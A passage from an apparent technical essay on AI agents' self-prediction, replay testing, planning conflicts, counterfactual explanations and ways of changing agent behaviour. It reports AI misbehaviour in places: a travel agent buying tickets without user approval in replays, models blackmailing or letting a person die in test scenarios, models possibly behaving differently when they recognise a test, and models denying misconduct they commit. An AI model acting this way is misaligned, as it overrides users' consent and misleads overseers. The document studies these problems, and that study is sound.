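Part of the reason seems to be that "Would you...?" prompts models to state a principle. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of those about a typical AI assistant. Describing the misconduct explicitly made the denials stronger. One Gemini model put its average rate of choosing wrong answers for points at 75% when the question was vague, and at zero when it described the behaviour plainly.

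Some changes to the question helped. When models were asked only which of two situations they were more likely to act in, the correlation was 0.22, even though they saw only descriptions of the situations. Models can answer this question without admitting to any particular rate, but the user doesn't learn the rate. Other rewordings were less reliable. Using slang and adding that models do this all the time produced a correlation of 0.47 for one model on one test, but flat denials or noise from other models.

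A builder who has no choice but to ask can use the form of question that was best calibrated in the study, which was about AI agents in general and included the exact details. For the travel program, the builder might describe the cancellation, the tickets on sale and the program's instructions, then ask how often a capable agent would buy a replacement without approval. The program should present the answer as a guess about agents of its kind.

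### Predicting the effect of a change

Users who ask "What would you do if...?" often have a particular change in mind. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models directly whether a change to a prompt would alter their answer.

One of their examples is a school arithmetic problem. Grace weighs 125 pounds, Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, and the model has to give their combined weight. Alex weighs 498 pounds, so the answer is 623. The researchers then added a note that Alex's recorded weight in this dataset was 497 pounds. With the note, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in 9 of 10 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 10, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 3.

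In a separate conversation, each model saw both versions and predicted that its answers to them would not differ, explaining that it would rely on the stated relationship and disregard the note. A careful person might do that, but the prediction was wrong for two of the three models. The researchers' scoring rule counts Claude's prediction as correct because most of its answers stayed the same, but a user who relied on that prediction would have been misled in 3 runs out of 10.

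The full benchmark has nine tasks, with questions drawn from mathematics, coding, safety and social bias. Two are close to "What would you do if...?", since they ask whether a change would alter the model's answer and how likely it is to do so. Five more ask the model to:

- estimate how likely it is to answer correctly;
- recall how confident it said it was;
- pick which of three changes would affect its answer most;
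- pick which part of a prompt matters most;
- estimate how often its output will have a certain feature.

The last two require free text. The model either predicts its whole output or writes an edit that would change its answer.

In a coding example, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that its program would call a built-in function from a list. The program did so in one of five runs, or 20%. Such estimates are scored as 1 minus the squared error, which here is 1 − 0.72², or about 0.48. In its reasoning, the model had mentioned the method it later used in the other four runs but had judged it unlikely.

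As with forecasts of rare events, a model that always predicts "no change" can get a high raw score. Zeng and colleagues therefore calculate a skill score by subtracting the score of a dummy predictor, which always gives the most common outcome or the average rate, from the model's raw score. A model that only matches the dummy gets a skill score of 0, and no model can exceed 1. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 0.147, and generally stronger models didn't consistently rank higher.

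The researchers then trained three smaller models on all the tasks together using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Average skill rose for all three. However, the dummy predictor scores zero on the two free-text tasks, so any success there counts fully as skill. The lower half of this table leaves out those two tasks, using averages calculated from the published scores.

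| Average skill | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine tasks, before training | −0.007 | 0.108 | 0.080 |
| All nine tasks, after training | 0.092 | 0.120 | 0.127 |
| Seven tasks without free text, before training | −0.104 | −0.013 | −0.027 |
| Seven tasks without free text, after training | 0.000 | −0.002 | −0.001 |

On those seven tasks, training only brought the models about level with the dummy predictor. None of them scored above zero on either of the two tasks closest to "What would you do if...?" Some of the improvement came from better formatting rather than better prediction. An answer in the wrong format gets the worst possible score, and Zeng and colleagues attribute 62% of GPT-OSS-20B's gain in raw score, 55% of Llama's and 12% of Qwen's to more answers in the right format.

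The dummy predictor is hard to beat because it uses the model's overall record, which the model itself doesn't have access to. But a builder who has run the system a few dozen times also has that record, so there is little point in asking the model for a prediction that is no better than the average of its past runs.

### The case for some self-knowledge

Earlier results were more encouraging. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to predict simple features of its own replies, such as the second word, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second model could, which they took as evidence that it had some privileged access to its own tendencies. The method worked on simple tasks but failed on more complex ones.

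Zeng and colleagues made a similar comparison, with mixed results. They trained models to predict how often a change would alter an answer. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did. Qwen scored 0.129 on its own behaviour against GPT-OSS-20B's 0.067, and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.125 on its own against Qwen's 0.085. But when they paired Qwen with the weaker Llama, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. General ability therefore seemed to matter at least as much as whether a model was predicting itself.

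Blandfort and Pawar found a small effect that could be self-knowledge. When models saw the exact items, their predictions held some information about their own behaviour that the average behaviour of other models didn't (a partial correlation of 0.12, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.20). They caution that skill at reading the items could produce the same result. Reading a question may involve some of the same processing as answering it, so a model's likely response could influence its prediction. If so, the effect would help more with questions that describe a situation in full, such as by including the exact text of a cancellation notice, than with general ones like "What do you usually do when trains are cancelled?"

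They also tried to teach four models self-knowledge by training them on records of their own answers. Given a group of yes-or-no questions, each model learned to predict how often it would answer yes. The researchers then tested how well the models could predict the strength of their own lean towards answering yes on 40 unfamiliar categories of question. All four improved, and Gemma-4-31B's correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.95.

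But training on the record can also change the behaviour that the record describes. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated at 0.95 with its behaviour before training and at 0.85 with its new behaviour, so they partly described the earlier model. Llama-3.3-70B's behaviour changed the most, yet its predictions fitted the new behaviour (0.93) better than the old (0.74). A builder who trains a model this way therefore has to measure its behaviour again afterwards. The training also didn't consistently improve how well the models predicted their behaviour on the original tests from the exact items.

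### Replaying the situation

The alternative to asking is replay, which takes six steps for a language-model agent.

1. *Fill in the details.* "If my train is cancelled" doesn't say when the program finds out, what other tickets are on sale or how quickly the user answers messages. The user can specify these or accept defaults that the program states.
2. *Start from a real record where possible.* Restore the conversation, bookings and saved preferences as they were just before the event, and change only what the question changes. Zeng and colleagues produced some of their training data in this way, by editing a recorded conversation at one point and running the model from there to the end.
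3. *Use the same system*, with the same model version, instructions, tools and settings. If the agent chooses partly at random, leave that setting alone.
4. *Replace every tool that affects the world* with a stand-in that records requests and returns realistic replies. The stand-in for the payment tool issues a ticket without charging anyone. A person or another language model plays the user.
5. *Decide what to count before the first run.* Count the requests that the agent sends to its tools, since its own account of what it did could be wrong.
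6. *Run the situation many times*, and report the count together with the assumed details.

The travel program predicted that it would ask before buying another ticket. To check this, the builder sets up a replay in which the railway cancels the train two hours before departure, the €140 flight is still on sale, and the user takes ten minutes to answer messages. The program counts as rebooking without asking if it sends a payment request before the user agrees, even if it has already messaged the user.

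In 20 hypothetical replays, the program rebooks without asking in 14, waits for an answer in 5, and reports the cancellation and stops in 1. The estimated rate of rebooking without asking is therefore 70%, with a 95% interval from about 48% to 85%. Even at the lower end, the program would buy a ticket without approval about half the time, so its prediction was wrong.

The user needs to hear the result in plain terms: "In 14 of 20 trial runs with your train cancelled, I bought the flight without waiting for your approval." This is more useful than a general warning that the program makes mistakes, because it lets the user decide whether to risk a €140 charge.

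The builder can also find out which details matter. Suppose that in a second set of 20 replays the user answers within one minute, and the program rebooks without asking in only 3 (15%, with an interval from about 5% to 36%). Much of the problem seems to come from the ten-minute wait, so the program's answer should mention the wait rather than give a single figure for all cancelled trains.

The number of replays needed depends on what the user wants to know. With 100 replays and the same 70% result, the interval would narrow to between about 60% and 78%, but someone who objects to any unapproved purchase already knows enough after 20. Detecting rare behaviour takes many more. If the program did something harmful in 1% of cancellations, 20 replays would have about an 82% chance of missing it. The builder would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

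### When replays give the wrong answer

The interval from 48% to 85% accounts only for random variation across 20 runs in one constructed situation. The difference between that situation and a real cancellation could add a larger error.

Blandfort and Pawar found that this problem can be serious. They had GPT-5.5 invent scenarios from a description of each test condition, ran the models on those scenarios and compared their behaviour with their behaviour in the original tests. The average correlation was only 0.14. It was no better, at 0.11, when GPT-5.5 was given the exact test items. Both figures are lower than the 0.24 that models reached when they read the exact items and predicted their own behaviour.

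Invented scenarios did best on a set of extreme situations in which an agent could blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die. The correlation was 0.56, but it fell to 0.27 when GPT-5.5 was given the original items. GPT-5.5 copied their format, such as an inbox full of emails, but usually failed to recreate the pressure that led to the harmful choice. Models behaved well in nearly all of its copies of the scenario where a person could die, although some had let the person die in up to 85% of runs of the original.

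A builder should therefore prefer a recorded situation to an invented one, and take most care to reproduce whatever might push the agent towards the unwanted action. For the cancelled train, this could be the approaching meeting, the falling number of seats and the user's silence. In a replay that copies the email layout but leaves plenty of time, the agent might ask the user every time. Records can't fully solve the problem, because a question about a future event always needs some invented details. Testing several versions with different details is therefore more informative than running one version many times.

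An agent may also act differently if it recognises a test. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never took the harmful action in the blackmail, leak and death scenarios, which had 24 conditions with 20 runs each. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their method can't show whether such models are safe or have noticed they are being evaluated. The travel program might recognise a test from a card number made up of zeros or a booking site that answers instantly.

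The builder can check for both problems by replaying cancellations from the log of past trips, starting each replay just before the program responded, and comparing the results with what it did at the time. If the program waited for approval in 6 of 20 real cancellations but in 18 of 20 replays, the replays are a poor guide and the builder needs to find out what differs. The program must be the same version in both cases, because otherwise a difference could come from a change in the program rather than a fault in the replay.

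Results also go out of date, because a new model version, a rewritten instruction or a different reasoning setting can change what the program does. The builder should store each result with the version and settings that produced it, and run the replay again when any of them changes. The same replays can later help check a change a user asks for.

Running a booking task 20 times may also take longer than a user is willing to wait. The builder can test the most important situations in advance, starting with those where the program might spend money or do something it can't undo. If the user asks about any other situation, the program could answer, "I haven't been tested on that. Agents like me would probably ask first, but I can't promise it." It could then offer to run the replays and report back before the user approves the trip.

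## Answering "What would have to change?"

The travel program has chosen the €90 train, but the user would prefer a refundable ticket. The user needs to know what to change to get one, preferably the smallest change that works, since each further change may mean giving up something else. Knowing what the program would do in other situations doesn't help the user much to find that change.

To get a different result, the user could drop or loosen a goal, supply a missing fact such as a driving licence number, or change how the program chooses. Changes to goals are the easiest to work out, because a planner can test them one by one. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020), a survey of systems that reason with explicit rules and models, found that existing explanations seldom tell users how to change a system to get a better result.

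### Conflicts and corrections

Suppose the user has three goals: to spend at most €100 (*B*, for budget), to hold a refundable ticket (*R*) and to arrive by 13:30 (*A*).

| Ticket | *B*: at most €100 | *R*: refundable | *A*: by 13:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train, €90 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Flight, €140 | No | Yes | Yes |

Neither ticket meets all three goals because the goals contain a minimal conflict. A minimal conflict is a set of goals that no plan can meet together, but dropping any one of them lets some plan meet the rest. The only one here is {*B*, *R*}. No plan meets {*B*, *R*, *A*} either, but that set isn't minimal, because *B* and *R* still conflict after the user drops *A*.

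A minimal correction is a set of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable, and it includes no goal that the user could have kept. The two minimal corrections here are {*B*} and {*R*}. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* defines both terms formally. Let *G* be the set of all the user's goals, and call a set of goals achievable if one plan can meet them all.

- *C* ⊆ *G* is a minimal conflict if *C* is not achievable but every proper subset of *C* is.
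- *K* ⊆ *G* is a minimal correction if *G* \ *K* (the goals left after removing *K*) is achievable, but *G* \ *K′* is not achievable for any proper subset *K′* of *K*.

A program that has all the conflicts can calculate the corrections from them. The minimal corrections are exactly the minimal sets of goals that include at least one goal from every conflict.

1. A plan that meets a set of goals also meets any part of that set, so dropping goals never makes an achievable set unachievable.
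2. Take any unachievable set and keep dropping goals as long as the rest stays unachievable. This has to stop, and it stops at a minimal conflict. A set is therefore unachievable exactly when it contains a minimal conflict.
3. Removing *K* from *G* works exactly when *G* \ *K* contains no minimal conflict, which means that *K* includes at least one goal from each of them.
4. The sets that work and the sets that hit every conflict are therefore the same sets, so the minimal ones are the same too.

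This is easy to see without a proof when there is only one conflict. Suppose the user now wants to arrive by 12:30 instead of 13:30, and call this goal *E*, for early. The train arrives at 13:10, so there are two conflicts, {*B*, *R*} and {*B*, *E*}. The minimal sets that hit both are {*B*} and {*R*, *E*}. The user can give up either the budget or both the refund and the early arrival. {*R*, *E*} is minimal even though it has two goals, because giving up only one of them leaves a conflict.

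### What the formulas compute

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* uses conflicts and corrections to answer question types that came from an interview with future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company. If no plan meets every goal the user insists on, the conflicts among those goals answer "Why?" and the corrections answer "How can I make it solvable?"

If there is a plan, let *T* be the goals it meets, *F* the goals it doesn't meet, and *Q* the goals in *F* that the user asks about. One formula serves for "Why not *Q*?", "What if I enforce *Q*?" and "Can I have *Q*?":

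min { *C* \ *Q* : *C* is a minimal conflict and *C* ⊆ *T* ∪ *Q* }

The program takes each conflict that involves only *Q* and goals the plan already meets, and removes *Q* from it. The user can't keep every goal in the remaining group after adding *Q*. The "min" means that the program discards any group that contains another group on the list.

"How can I get *Q*?" uses the corrections instead:

min { *K* \ *F* : *K* is a minimal correction and *K* ∩ *Q* = ∅ }

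Here the program takes each correction that leaves *Q* unchanged and removes the goals that the plan doesn't meet anyway, since the user loses nothing by giving those up. The remaining goals are the ones the user would have to sacrifice.

For the €90 train and the original three goals, *T* is {*B*, *A*} and *F* is {*R*}. If the user asks about *R*, both formulas return one set, {*B*}.

| Question | Answer |
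|---|---|
| "Why isn't my ticket refundable?" | "A refundable ticket conflicts with your €100 limit." |
| "What if I insist on a refundable ticket?" | "You would have to go over €100." |
| "Can I have a refundable ticket?" | "No." |
| "How can I get a refundable ticket?" | "Give up the €100 limit." |

The answer is "No" because the framework assumes that someone who asks "Can I?" doesn't want to give up any goal the plan already meets. The researchers based this assumption on sample answers from human planners, who never considered giving one up. But a traveller who would happily pay €140 could take a bare "No" as final, so the program should say "Not for €100."

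A builder also has to distinguish a result with no sets from one that includes the empty set, because each means opposite things in the two formulas. If the conflict formula returns no sets, or the correction formula's result includes the empty set, the user can have *Q* without giving up any other goal. If the conflict formula's result includes the empty set, or the correction formula returns no sets, the goals in *Q* can't be met together.

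The two formulas can also give different sets. Suppose the plan is the flight, the user wants to arrive by 12:30, and the question is about staying under €100. The conflict formula returns {*R*} and {*E*} as separate sets, while the correction formula returns {*R*, *E*}. The paper points out that any single set is enough to answer a question. One conflict is enough to explain why the ticket costs more than €100, but a user who was told only about the refund and gave it up would find that the early arrival still ruled out a ticket under €100, so it is safer to give the correction as well.

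The paper's running example appears to contain a misprint. A parent wants to go shopping (*S*), cook dinner (*C*) and take the children to a sports match (*M*), but dinner and the match are both in the evening. The paper lists the minimal conflicts as {{*C*}, {*M*}}, which would mean that each activity is impossible on its own. By the paper's definition, there should be one conflict, {*C*, *M*}. The printed corrections, {*C*} and {*M*}, are right, since they are the minimal sets that hit {*C*, *M*}. If {*C*} and {*M*} were the conflicts, the only correction would be to give up both activities, and the answer to "How can I find time to cook dinner?" would be that it is impossible, whereas the paper's answer is to cancel the match.

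### From dropping a limit to raising it

"Give up the €100 limit" asks for more than necessary, since the user doesn't need an unlimited budget. As Dev Gupta, Genc and O'Sullivan (2022), in *Finding counterfactual explanations through constraint relaxations*, point out, users may prefer to learn how to change a constraint instead of removing it. For a single ticket, the new limit is the lowest price among the tickets that meet the other goals:

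new limit = min { price of *t* : *t* is refundable and arrives by 13:30 }

Only the flight qualifies, so the answer to "How can I get a refundable ticket?" is "Raise your limit to €140."

This answer holds only for the tickets the program has found. If it had also found the flexible train fare, the user would only need to raise the limit to €125.

Raising the limit also doesn't guarantee that the program will buy a refundable ticket. If it books the cheapest ticket that meets the user's requirements, it will still take the €90 train when the limit is €140. The user has to raise the limit and make refundability a requirement.

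When a plan has many steps, the program can't simply look up the new limit. Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann (2022), in *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations*, developed a method for these cases. A relaxed version of a task is one in which every plan that worked before still works, such as the same task with more battery power or a longer time window. A relaxed version resolves a conflict minimally if it removes the conflict and no less relaxed version does.

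In their example, a planetary rover can upload data only between times 4 and 6, which is too short a window for two particular samples. The method finds two minimal changes: the window could open three time units earlier or close one unit later. Opening it one unit earlier and closing it one unit later would also work, but this isn't minimal, because the later closing time alone is enough.

The simplest way to find such changes is to recalculate the conflicts for every relaxed version, and the rover example has 25 of these for the upload window alone. Eifler and colleagues reduce the work by relying on the fact that whatever is achievable under a tight limit stays achievable under a looser one. One of their algorithms carries over the sets of goals already reached. The other also resumes the search at the points where the tighter limit had stopped it. Both did better than the simple method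 on problems with limited resources or time windows. But both algorithms check only the relaxed versions the builder lists, so a program that tests budgets in steps of €50 would tell the traveller to raise the limit to €150.

### Changing the facts instead of the goals

Sometimes a fact about the situation would have to change, rather than the goal. *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) describes a household robot in the living room that is ordered to tidy the kitchen table. It can't find a plan because the kitchen door is locked. Telling the robot to forget the table would remove the problem but wouldn't explain it. A more useful answer is that the robot could do the job if the door were unlocked.

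Göbelbecker and colleagues call such an answer an excuse. An excuse is a change to the starting situation, possibly including new objects, that makes the task solvable. The change must not alter any fact that could itself make the goal true. If the goal is for the robot to be in the kitchen, for example, an excuse can't place it there. They then narrow down the possible excuses in three steps.

- An excuse is *acceptable* if no other excuse makes only some of the same changes. Moving two keys within reach isn't acceptable if moving one is enough.
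- It is *good* if no better excuse explains it. "The door is unlocked" is a poor excuse if the robot could unlock the door itself with a key, because a key within reach would explain the open door. Some excuses explain each other in a circle, and these count as equally good.
- It is *perfect* if it has the lowest cost among the good ones, using costs that the builder assigns to each kind of change.

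An ordinary planner can find excuses if the builder gives it extra actions that change facts or add objects. The planner may use these actions only before its first normal action, and each carries such a high penalty that the planner always chooses a longer plan over an additional change. The extra actions at the start of the finished plan are the excuse.

Finding an excuse is often quick, but finding the one with the lowest cost can be slow. In one delivery problem, from which the researchers had deleted facts in four rounds, a fast search took about one second to find an excuse with a cost of 5.5. A search that guarantees the lowest cost took 29 minutes to find one with a cost of 4.5. For many of the larger problems, the slower search didn't finish within the half-hour limit. These times are from 2010, and a current computer would be faster.

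Krarup and colleagues consider proofs that a task has no solution unsatisfying as explanations, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) treats them as debugging information for developers. An excuse, by contrast, can give the user something to do. The travel program had to leave booking a hire car to the user because it had no driving licence on file, so it could say, "I could book the car myself if you added your licence."

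### Counterfactual explanations of decisions

The same idea applies to a model that makes a decision about a person, such as whether to grant a loan. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the person's data that would have led to a different decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) connected these explanations with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. They discussed using such explanations to understand a decision, contest it and alter future decisions.

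In the usual definition, *f* is the model, *x* the person's data, *y′* the decision they wanted and *d* a measure of distance between two sets of data. The explanation is

*x\** = arg min *d*(*x*, *x′*) over all *x′* with *f*(*x′*) = *y′*,

which is the closest set of data that would have produced the decision *y′*. A program can look for it by running the model on altered data, without reading the model's internal workings.

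*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model puts a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 at high risk of heart disease, and a clinician asks what would have to change for it to predict low risk. The model answers that it would have predicted low risk at a blood pressure of 110. If 125 would have been enough, the answer is true but gives the patient a lower target than necessary.

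### When the smallest change doesn't help

The user may be unable to make the nearest change. One of Mayne and colleagues' tasks is to predict from age and education whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. For a 24-year-old, the nearest change might be to be 30 instead. A builder can exclude such changes or penalise them heavily, as with excuses, and can allow some values to move in only one direction. The nearest remaining change may then be much larger, or there may be none, in which case the program should report that.

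Still, a change that nobody can make may help someone contest a decision. If a loan application would have succeeded with only the applicant's sex changed, the applicant can't act on this but has good grounds for a complaint. The builder therefore needs to know why the user is asking before removing any changes from the list.

Another difficulty is the number of possible answers. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, the main task for the user study had 19 goals, 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. The number of conflicts and the number of corrections can both grow exponentially with the number of goals. Calculating them took so long that the researchers did it in advance, so participants couldn't add their own goals. *RADAR-X* (2020), a planning interface that tests subsets of a user's requested actions one at a time, has the same problem. It can present the conflicts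 for the user to resolve, or the largest parts of the request that are still possible, but both take a lot of computation to find.

Users don't need to see all 313 corrections. The "how" formula already removes those that give up what the user asked for, and the user can mark other goals as fixed. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) suggests focusing on the latest changes that made the task unsolvable, so users can judge the decision they just made. Choosing the shortest correction is simple but can go wrong, because a user might gladly give up two minor preferences to keep the budget. Chakraborti and colleagues similarly found that people valued some corrections to a user's mistaken picture of a planning problem more than others that were equivalent in theory. It makes sense to show a few corrections that differ in what the user gives up, and to let the user then rule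 out more goals.

The hardest objection is that a change that alters a model's output may not alter anything in the world. If someone typed 110 instead of 135 for the patient's blood pressure, the model would predict low risk, but his heart would be no healthier. Lowering his actual blood pressure might help, but the model's reaction to the number can't show by how much, because the model may have learned from patients whose low blood pressure came with other advantages, such as regular exercise.

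One reply is that a counterfactual explanation only makes a claim about the model. It is true if the model gives the other output when the data are changed as described, and that is enough for checking which data the model relies on. It may also be enough for a loan applicant, because the model's output is the decision the applicant wants to change. But when the applicant changes one piece of data, others may change too. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job has a higher income but less time with their employer, which may make the model less likely to approve the loan.

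A patient who wants to avoid heart disease needs a prediction of what lowering his blood pressure would do, which requires knowledge of causes. The program should therefore word answers about the model differently from answers about the patient's health. "The model would have predicted low risk at 110" describes a test of the model, while "Lowering your blood pressure to 110 would reduce your risk" is medical advice and needs medical evidence.

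### Asking a language model without a solver

A language model will readily suggest a change when asked. Mayne and colleagues tested whether such suggestions are correct by giving seven models three prediction tasks, about income, house prices and heart disease. Each task had only two to four features, so they could record a model's prediction for every combination of feature values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, and find the smallest change that would alter a prediction. They then asked the model for a change and, in a new conversation, had it make a prediction from the altered data.

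When the researchers asked only for a change, the suggestions usually worked but were far larger than necessary. The changes suggested by OpenAI's o3 always altered its own prediction, but on heart disease they exceeded the smallest sufficient change by an average of half the possible range. When asked what would make it predict a house price above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest value for every feature in 46% of cases.

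When the researchers asked for the smallest change instead of any change, the models tended to change too little. On the income task, the average share of suggestions that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, the models found a smallest sufficient change in 14.9% of cases, up from 2.9%. Unstable predictions don't seem to explain the failures, since 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed suggestions on the income task failed under all 50 rewordings of the question.

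In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, to edit a short text so that their own classification of it would change. One task was to classify a film review as positive or negative. Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the share of edits that worked.

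Mayne and colleagues, however, found no clear link between a model's general ability and its results. The two findings are compatible. Kalyvas and colleagues included very small models, which often fail to change their own classification, whereas the smallest model Mayne and colleagues tested had 27 billion parameters. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how close each edit was to the original text, but could not identify the smallest edit that would have worked. Neither study included the newest models, which may do better.

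An answer can also look better without being more accurate. When Kalyvas and colleagues had the models name the key evidence before editing, the edits stayed closer to the original and more often affected words that human annotators had marked as important, but they changed the model's classification less often. A user who judged these edits by how sensible they looked would prefer the less reliable ones. The edit-writing task in the benchmark by Zeng, Assis and Wang tests much the same ability.

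A builder should therefore treat a language model's suggestion as a candidate to test. If a planner or a search over tickets can work out the change, the program should use that result and have the language model only word the answer. If the question is about the language model's own choices, the program can apply the suggested change in a replay and check whether the behaviour follows. When a suggestion works, the program can undo parts of it one at a time and leave out any that turn out to be unnecessary.

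To find the lowest number that works, the program can repeatedly halve the range. Suppose the test succeeds with the language model's suggested budget of €200 but fails with €100. The program next tests €150, then €125 if €150 works, and finds the lowest working budget to the nearest euro in at most seven tests. This assumes that raising a working budget never makes it fail, which is true of a search over tickets but might not be true of an agent that chooses partly at random. Such an agent also needs repeated runs for each test, so seven tests of 20 runs each would take 140 runs.

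## Adding or altering a behaviour and checking the result

Raising a price limit or adding a driving licence number can fix one trip. For a more lasting change, the travel program's user might type, "Never buy a non-refundable ticket without asking me." The program can save that sentence and reply that it will comply, but whether it then asks before every such purchase depends on where it keeps the sentence, what other instructions it has, and how reliably its language model follows its instructions.

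### Six ways to change a system

| Change | How long it lasts | How firmly it binds | Who can make it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting one run | Until the task ends | Fairly well, while the correction is recent | Any user | The same mistake returns on the next trip |
| Standing instruction in memory or a settings file | Until someone deletes it, if the product loads it every time | The model can overlook it | The user, or anyone who can edit the file | The model remembers the rule and breaks it anyway |
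| Rule or permission outside the model | Until someone changes the code or setting | It blocks the action whatever the model decides | The builder, or the user if there is a setting for it | The data are wrong, or the action takes a route the rule doesn't cover |
| New skill or script | Until someone replaces it | The steps run as written, if the model uses the script | Someone who can write or review the steps | A situation comes up that the steps didn't allow for |
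| Demonstration | As long as the system keeps the example | Loosely, because the system must infer the lesson | Anyone who can do the task | The system copies the wrong feature |
| Further training | Until another model replaces the trained one | It makes behaviour more or less likely | The model's developer, or a builder with access to training | Other behaviour changes too |

Only a rule outside the model takes the decision away from it. If the program has no permission to pay, it can't buy a ticket, whatever it concludes about the user's wishes. A script comes close because its steps run in a fixed order, but the model usually still decides when to run it.

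How long a standing instruction lasts depends on the product. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of coding agents (programs that write and edit software), lists five that keep no memory between tasks and five that do. Some agents without memory still load instruction files that the user wrote. In Cline and Gemini CLI, the language model also writes lasting instructions for itself, and Cline reads rule files meant for other agents. An agent can therefore follow standing instructions that its user never gave. A program should be able to list all its standing instructions and their sources.

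### Putting the control next to the answer

People often ask why something happened because they want to fix it, so a builder can put controls for changing it next to the answer. Vermeulen, Vanderhulst and colleagues did this in *PervasiveCrystal*, using a museum room fitted with sensors and screens. In their example, a visitor waves at a screen to start a film, and the lights go out. The visitor opens a menu of recent events and picks "Why did the lights go out?" The answer is that a film started, and that it started because a camera sensed motion. One button below the answer turns the lights back on, and another opens a panel for adjusting each light. If the film doesn't start, the visitor can ask why not and press a button that starts it anyway.

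Each rule that controls the room has an event, a condition and an action. The developers added an inverse action to each rule to support the undo button. When a rule runs, the system saves the relevant settings so that the inverse action can restore them.

This corrects only one run. The rule that turns the lights off during films stays in place, so the lights will go out again when the next film starts. A visitor who always wants them on needs a developer to change the rule.

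Five volunteers, four of whom had programming experience, tried an early version. All found out why three events had happened. Three got the room to do what they wanted without help, and the other two needed a few hints. Most used the panels. The buttons were labelled "undo" and "do", which made their effects hard to predict, so Vermeulen and colleagues relabelled them with specific actions such as "Stop video". A test with five people can reveal a bad label, but it is too small to estimate how many visitors would succeed.

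*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) goes further with EluciDebug, a prototype that users correct by editing its explanation. EluciDebug sorts messages into a hockey folder and a baseball folder. It shows the words it relies on, with bars for how strongly each word points to each folder. Users can add or remove words and drag the bars up or down. The design follows four principles: users should be able to act on an explanation directly, reverse any change and see the effect of each small change, and the system should always honour their feedback.

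Honouring feedback took some mathematics. EluciDebug estimates the probability of word *n* in folder *c* as

Pr(*wₙ* | *c*) = (*pₙ* + *Fₙ*) / (Σ*p* + Σ*F*),

where *Fₙ* is how often the word has appeared in the folder's training messages, *pₙ* is a number of imaginary extra appearances, and the sums run over all words. Dragging a bar up raises *pₙ*. Suppose a word has appeared twice and the user raises *pₙ* to 8, so that the user's view makes up 8 of 10 appearances. If the folder grows and the word has now appeared 32 times, the same 8 make up only 8 of 40. The user's correction would fade without anyone withdrawing it. EluciDebug prevents this by recalculating *pₙ* to keep the ratio constant, which here means raising it to 128.

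Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to make a message sorter as accurate as possible. Forty used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only put messages in the right folder. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines two kinds of accuracy, the EluciDebug group's sorters averaged 0.85 and the other group's 0.77. The EluciDebug group also scored 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how the sorter worked, while the other group scored 10.4.

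Plain sorting did better in one analysis. The sorters that participants used relied on a short list of words. When the researchers recalculated the results using every word in the sorted messages, the group without explanations scored 0.94, compared with 0.87 for the EluciDebug group. The group without explanations had sorted an average of 182 messages, and the EluciDebug group had sorted 47. Giving many examples can therefore work better than explaining, if examples are easy to provide.

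Examples are rarely easy to provide for the travel program, since each one is a trip, and they are also ambiguous. Kulesza and colleagues describe a user who moves a colleague's message about hockey into a sports folder and has to hope that the program learns from the topic and not the sender. Similarly, if the traveller shows a preference by booking a refundable 09:00 train, the program might learn to prefer 09:00. Stating the preference for refundable tickets in a sentence avoids that confusion. However, EluciDebug could apply its users' corrections exactly, because its model gives each word a number that people can adjust, and a language model has no such number for refundability.

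### Turning plain language into steps

Another way to make a sentence binding is to turn it into a procedure that the user can inspect. *LLM-Assisted Modeling of Semantic Web-Enabled Multi-Agents Systems with AJAN* (Hechehouche, Antakli and Klusch, 2025) describes an editor that does this for software agents. The user types or speaks an instruction, such as to pick up the blue block and put it on the purple one if that is clear, or on the orange one if not. A language model converts the instruction into a behaviour tree, a diagram of actions and conditions that the agent works through in order.

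If the user says "lift" and the agent has no action by that name, the editor asks whether they mean "pick up", "unstack" or something else. It also saves some of the user's clarifications for later. In one mode, the tree appears on screen, where the user can change, save or run it. In the other, the tree goes straight to a running agent, which is quicker but gives the user no chance to catch a misreading.

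Hechehouche and colleagues argue that the editor lets non-experts take part in designing agents, but they support this with an application example, not a test with users. Such a test would need to show whether people notice when the tree differs from what they meant. A traveller might approve a tree that checks the refund terms before it chooses a ticket, without noticing that it doesn't check again if that ticket sells out and the program picks another.

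### How well agents keep standing instructions

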